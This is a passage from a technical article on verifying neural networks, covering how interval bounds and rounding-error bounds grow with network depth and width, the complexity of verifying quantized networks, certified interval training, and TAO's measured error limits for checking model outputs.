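Much of the loss has the same cause as the looseness of interval arithmetic. Suppose a score is the sum of one term that depends on x and y and another that depends on y and z. Minimising the terms separately is fast but may use a different y in each. If the second term depends mostly on y, we can average it over z, add that average to the first term, and minimise only the small remainder separately. With this change, the guarantee from pairs of numbers rose from 34.9% to 70.2% for about the same amount of computation.

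How the proof bounds the leftover scores matters as much. A bound that uses only the sizes of the matrix components guaranteed 28.4%, and one that also tracks how much the entries within each row can differ guaranteed 67.5%. Another part of the network carries the last number directly to the output and has almost no effect on the real network's answers. For that part, the same change raised the guarantee from 0.0003% to 63.3%.

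The attention table is a product of several matrices. The researchers also tried simplifying each matrix separately, which avoids multiplying them. The part left over from each simplification was small, but the proof had to cover the worst way these parts could combine. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

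## How cost and looseness grow with the network

A larger network makes an interval pass slower and its intervals wider. The extra time is manageable, but the intervals can widen so fast that the bounds are useless after a few layers. This happens because the pass handles one layer at a time. Jason Gross and colleagues had a similar loss when they simplified several matrices one at a time, which removed most of their accuracy guarantee.

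### What the bounds cost to compute

Most of a network's computation is multiplying weight matrices by vectors of activations. A layer with n inputs and n outputs takes n² multiplications, so doubling the width of every layer quadruples the computation, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. Interval methods scale the same way, but with a larger constant factor.

| Calculation | Work |
|---|---|
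| Ordinary run | 1 matrix product per layer |
| Interval pass, centre and radius | 2 per layer |
| Interval pass, endpoints | 4 per layer |
| Difference tracking, with passes for f and g | about 8 per layer |
| Linear bounds | as many network evaluations as there are inputs, roughly |
| Optimization-based tightening | 2 optimization problems per neuron |

Difference tracking needs two products for the pass through f, two for the pass through g and four for the recursion. The estimate for linear bounds, from *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound*, implies hundreds of evaluations for a 28 × 28 pixel image. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes the method in the last row, which finds each neuron's lower and upper limits by solving a minimization and a maximization. This method can account for links between neurons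 that interval arithmetic ignores, but it requires solving 512 optimization problems for a layer of 256 neurons.

In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) timed training for a seven-layer image classifier on one graphics processor. One pass through the training data took 30.0 seconds with ordinary training and 54.8 seconds with interval bounds, close to the factor of two in the table.

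Tsao and Talbot found that outward rounding can add much more time if the processor keeps switching its rounding mode. A verifier can avoid this by rounding to nearest in 64-bit arithmetic and then widening each interval by a bound on the verifier's own rounding error.

### How fast the intervals widen

A rotation shows why intervals widen. When a square whose coordinates both run from −1 to 1 is rotated by 45°, its corners land on the axes at a distance of √2 from the center, so the smallest upright box around it has a radius of √2, or about 1.41. A second 45° rotation restores the square's original outline, but the interval pass rotates the larger box and computes a radius of 2. After eight rotations, every point is back where it started, but the computed radius is 16. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) uses rotations in many dimensions to show that intervals can grow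 exponentially with depth even in a network without activation functions.

An ordinary layer multiplies the radius by |W|. To estimate the growth, suppose that every layer has n neurons and no biases, and that the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a common initialization for ReLU networks.

- The average absolute value of a weight is √(2/π) × √(2/n), or about 1.13/√n.
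- Each neuron has n weights, so their absolute values add up to about 1.13√n. For 256 neurons this is 18.
- ReLU halves the width on average. Reversing the signs of a neuron's weights turns its interval [l, u] into [−u, −l]. The two cases are equally likely, and their widths after ReLU add up to u − l.

Each layer therefore multiplies the average radius by about 0.56√n, which is about 9 for 256 neurons. Five layers multiply it by about 60,000, so an uncertainty of 0.001 in each input grows to about 60. Shi and colleagues derived the general form of this growth factor, n/2 times the average absolute weight. For a layer with 32,768 inputs and another common choice of starting weights, they calculated a factor of about 45.

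The true outputs move far less, because positive and negative contributions largely cancel. If the input box is so small that no neuron switches on or off within it, the worst input change in the box moves a typical fifth-layer neuron's pre-ReLU value by only about 18 times the input radius, the same as in the first layer. The interval pass gives a bound of about 120,000 times the input radius, so its interval is more than 6,000 times too wide.

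Trained weights are not independent random draws, so the estimate needs checking against real networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* measures "tightness", the width of the narrowest possible output box divided by the width of the box from the interval pass. For a four-layer classifier of small colour photographs, trained to resist attacks without using interval bounds, the tightness was 0.001, meaning the intervals were about 1,000 times too wide. The random-weight estimate gives about 740 for four layers of 256 neurons, but the classifier's layers have different shapes, so we can only compare orders of magnitude. The tightness measurement also assumes small input changes. On one small digit classifier, the measurement's average error was at most 2.2% when checked against an exact solver.

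The difference interval between f and g can grow at the same rate, because the recursion multiplies the incoming difference by |W_f|. In Zhang and colleagues' digit-classifier experiments, each extra hidden layer of 100 neurons multiplied the width computed by the interval recursion by almost 7, compared with the random-weight estimate of 5.6.

This growth limits how coarsely we can round g. If each extra layer multiplies the difference by 9, we need a grid about nine times finer per layer to keep τ the same, which takes roughly three more bits per weight each time.

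### Rounding error in deep networks

Depth increases the bound on the arithmetic gap in the same way. Each layer adds new rounding error, and every later layer multiplies the inherited bound by |W|. Consider again the random network with 256 neurons per layer, and let s be the standard deviation of a neuron's sum before ReLU. These weights keep s roughly constant from layer to layer. If the first layer's inputs resemble the later activations, the layered bound for one input works out as follows:

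- The absolute values of the terms in each sum add up to about 7.2s.
- In 32-bit arithmetic γ₂₅₇ is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, so each layer's own rounding adds at most about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ s.
- About half the neurons are off and pass on no error, so each later layer multiplies the inherited bound by about 9.
- In the fifth layer, the total is about 0.82s.

The bound on the error is nearly as large as a typical output after five layers and over seven times as large after six. Rounding in the first layer accounts for almost nine-tenths of the five-layer total, so tightening the bound there would help most. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same bound is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ s.

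The exponential growth comes from assuming that all the errors push in the worst direction. Real errors do not grow this way. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) describe a system for checking results computed on someone else's hardware. They ran large models on four types of graphics processor and compared the results after each operation, such as a matrix product. Average differences were typically between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, with occasional spikes but no systematic increase with depth.

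### Rounding error in wide layers

Width matters because γₙ depends on nu, the number of terms times the unit roundoff. Large language models often add 4,096 or more products in a single sum. The table gives nu for 4,096 terms and the number of terms at which the bound stops applying.

| Format of the running sum | nu for 4,096 terms | No bound from |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ | 9 × 10¹⁵ terms |
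| 32-bit | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 16.8 million terms |
| 16-bit IEEE | 2 | 2,048 terms |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 256 terms |

If a machine adds 4,096 ones in order in 16-bit arithmetic, the total stops growing at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back down. The result is half the correct sum.

Hardware can avoid this by multiplying 16-bit numbers but keeping the running total in 32 bits. The product of two numbers with 11 significant bits has at most 22, so it fits exactly in a 32-bit number, barring overflow or underflow. Only the additions and the final conversion back to 16 bits then introduce rounding error.

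Yao and colleagues also use a probabilistic bound that treats rounding errors as random and grows with √n instead of n. For a sum of n numbers, the bound is about 4u√n times the sum of their absolute values, and it holds with probability at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, it is about 16 times smaller than the worst-case bound. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is still usable, at about 0.13 times the sum of absolute values.

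But the errors in the sum of ones all have the same sign, so its relative error of 0.5 exceeds this limit. The probability also applies to each sum separately, so a million sums could have up to 670 failures on average.

### What complexity theory adds

Exact solvers avoid loose intervals, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification can refer to individual bits of the output. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Researchers believe it contains problems much harder than those in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly.

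This result seemed to show that rounding the activations makes verification harder. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, dispute that reading. They separate linear specifications, such as "output 1 exceeds output 2 by at least 0.3", from bit-vector specifications, which can refer to single bits. They also separate networks already stored in a number format from networks with exact weights that come with instructions about which format to use. Their results for finding an input that meets given conditions are:

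| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | NP-complete | not covered |
| Already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point format given separately, fixed exponent length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Any floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, within NEXPTIME |

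Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the specification language. Their table suggests that how the format is given also matters, because bit-vector specifications add no difficulty when the network is already stored in its format. A short format description can specify an enormous number of bits. The 2021 proof relies on this, using neurons with 2^k bits, where k depends on the logical formula that the network encodes. A network running on 32-bit hardware does not use such a wide format.

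The last row remains partly open because of how floating-point addition works. A machine can add fixed-point numbers digit by digit, storing only a carry. To add floating-point numbers with different exponents, it must first align them, and it may need to store as many digits as it shifts. The best upper bound Alsmann and colleagues could prove is NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time.

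The margin condition in the 2τ rule is linear, so the search for a violation is NP-complete whether g rounds only its weights or also its activations. The search is also NP-complete for f, so worst-case theory gives no reason to expect g to be easier to verify than f.

### What intervals can never prove

Some of the looseness would remain even if we could choose the network freely. Suppose the inputs −2 and 2 belong to one class and 0 to the other, and the network computes 1 − relu(x) − relu(−x) = 1 − |x|. A positive output assigns the input to the same class as 0, so the decision is correct for every input less than 1 away from 0. For inputs between −0.6 and 0.6, the true output is at least 0.4. The interval pass bounds each ReLU term between 0 and 0.6 and subtracts both maxima from 1, which gives a lower limit of −0.2. Splitting the region at 0 removes the looseness in this example.

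*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that no choice of ReLU network removes this loss entirely. For some one-dimensional datasets with only three points, intervals cannot completely prove the correct classification for any ReLU network. For networks with a single hidden layer, interval proofs fail on some simple datasets even when they do not have to be complete, although these networks can approximate any continuous function.

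These limits are consistent with the theorem of Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, which shows that suitable networks can bring interval bounds arbitrarily close to the true range, but not that they can make the bounds exact.

Networks with rounded activations can avoid the three-point limit because their outputs can jump. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues proved in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) that a quantized network can robustly classify any one-dimensional dataset whose points are at least 2ε apart, where ε is the permitted change. The number of neurons their proof requires grows with the number of data points and the number of grid steps within ε.

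Floating-point networks can do even better, since they too have only finitely many inputs. Hwang and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for any function after rounding, a floating-point network can give exact interval bounds on every box with inputs between −1 and 1. They also proved that, for any robust classifier, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and has interval bounds that prove its robustness.

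The theorem starts from a function and provides a new network for it, with different weights, so it does not tighten the bounds of an existing network. We could choose f̂ as the function, but the new network would have to reproduce f̂ on every floating-point input, and anyone who could check all of those inputs would not need intervals to know the decisions.

### Training for tight intervals

If f is not yet trained, interval training like that used by Gowal and colleagues can tighten its bounds. An interval pass uses the same operations as a ReLU network, so ordinary training software can do this by adjusting the weights.

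Shi and colleagues first tried smaller starting weights, with a standard deviation of √(2π)/n, which makes the growth factor exactly 1 on average. For 256 inputs, these weights are about nine times smaller than those in the earlier calculation. But the true outputs shrink too, so the intervals are just as loose relative to the outputs. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* also points out that rescaling the weights cannot change tightness. To tighten the intervals, training has to change the pattern of the weights so that fewer terms cancel.

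Interval training also tends to switch neurons off, because a neuron that is always off has an interval of zero width. To counter this, Shi and colleagues normalized the sums in every layer and penalized an imbalance between active and inactive neurons. With these changes and the smaller starting weights, they needed 160 passes through the training data, compared with up to 3,200 for earlier methods. Their best network was provably correct on 34.97% of test photographs when each pixel could change by 8 levels out of 255.

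Tight intervals cost accuracy. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* compares training methods on the same four-layer photograph classifier, with changes of up to 2 levels per pixel:

| Training method | Tightness | Accuracy | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack examples only (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| Weak interval penalty (IBP-R) | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| Intervals over small subregions (SABR) | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
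| Intervals over the whole region (IBP) | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

The "proved robust" column comes from stronger verifiers than a plain interval pass, and the IBP-R percentages come from earlier work. The network with the tightest intervals has the lowest accuracy and the fewest images proved robust. At 8 levels per pixel, however, the verifiers proved about 31% of images robust for both SABR and IBP, compared with 27.9% for IBP-R.

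The researchers also found that width helps interval training more than depth does. The share of training images that were proved robust peaked at seven layers and then fell, while widening the layers kept raising it, by shrinking amounts. This matches the theory for untrained networks, in which tightness falls exponentially with depth but only with the square root of width.

Lechner and colleagues adapted interval training to networks that round both weights and activations to 8 bits. Their interval pass includes the rounding and clipping of every neuron. They then tried to verify each image within 20 seconds by splitting its input region. The table gives accuracy on unchanged images and the share proved robust when each pixel could change by up to 1 or 4 steps.

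| Task | Unchanged | 1 step | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.2% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Clothing | 86.3% | 80.0% | 59.8% |
| Colour photographs, stronger weight penalty | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| Colour photographs, weaker weight penalty | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier method of Henzinger and colleagues reached 53% for digits at 4 steps. Splitting reduced the share of undecided digit images only from 3.51% to 3.47%, so almost all the improvement came from training.

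On photographs, the networks were either accurate or provably robust, but not both. Larger networks reached high accuracy on all three tasks but yielded no proofs of robustness. Lechner and colleagues traced this failure to clipping. The interval limits reached the ends of the available range even when the actual activations did not. A small change in the weights then no longer moved the limits, so training had no signal for improving them.

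These proofs apply to the quantized network, so transferring them to f would still require a bound on the difference between the two networks. Training f for tight intervals could reduce that bound too, provided it makes the row sums of |W_f| smaller. Such training might also make the transfer unnecessary.

### Measured error limits for large models

TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues, bounds the rounding error of each operation separately, using the inputs that the operation actually received. It does not carry these bounds through the network, which Yao and colleagues call impractical for deep models. When two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the disputed part of the calculation to a single operation, then check whether its output lies within the worst-case bound.

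TAO also uses measured limits. To set them, the researchers ran each model on 50 sample inputs and several types of graphics processor, recorded the largest differences for each operation, and multiplied them by 3. For transformers, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the worst-case bounds. If a disputed output passes the worst-case check, a committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output is within the measured limits.

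The researchers tested the limits by searching for errors that would change a model's answer while staying within the permitted size at every operation. The table gives the success rate averaged over five equal groups of target answers.

| Model | Worst-case bounds | Probabilistic bounds | Measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large (language) | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 (images) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
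| Qwen3-8B (language) | 9% | 1.5% | 0% |

The successes in the first column show how little these worst-case bounds can prove about large models. In each one, the bounds allow a combination of errors that changes the answer, even though real machines may never produce that combination. A proof that relies on these bounds alone therefore could not have guaranteed the original answer.

The measured limits are not guaranteed to hold for every input and machine, because an unusual input, a new processor or a new software library could produce a larger error than the calibration runs did. The zeros in the last column show that one search method found no harmful combination of errors, but such a combination may still exist. The committee's verdict also depends on most of its members being honest. If we used a measured limit in place of A in the 2τ rule, the transferred decision would depend partly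 on testing. TAO does not attempt such a transfer, since it compares runs of the same network on one input at a time.

### The size of networks with proofs

Proofs that compare an original network with a simplified or retrained copy have covered much smaller networks than TAO. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's published thresholds include some for networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. The retrained collision-avoidance network of Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues has 300 hidden neurons, and their bound preserves any decision with a lead above 0.1.

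The largest digit classifiers tested by Paulsen and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues have about four million weights, but the bounds for them cover only one class's output, which is not enough to determine the decision. Qwen3-8B, the largest language model in the TAO experiments, has about 2,000 times as many weights. None of these four comparison studies proved a bound that also covers the rounding that occurs when the original network runs in floating point.
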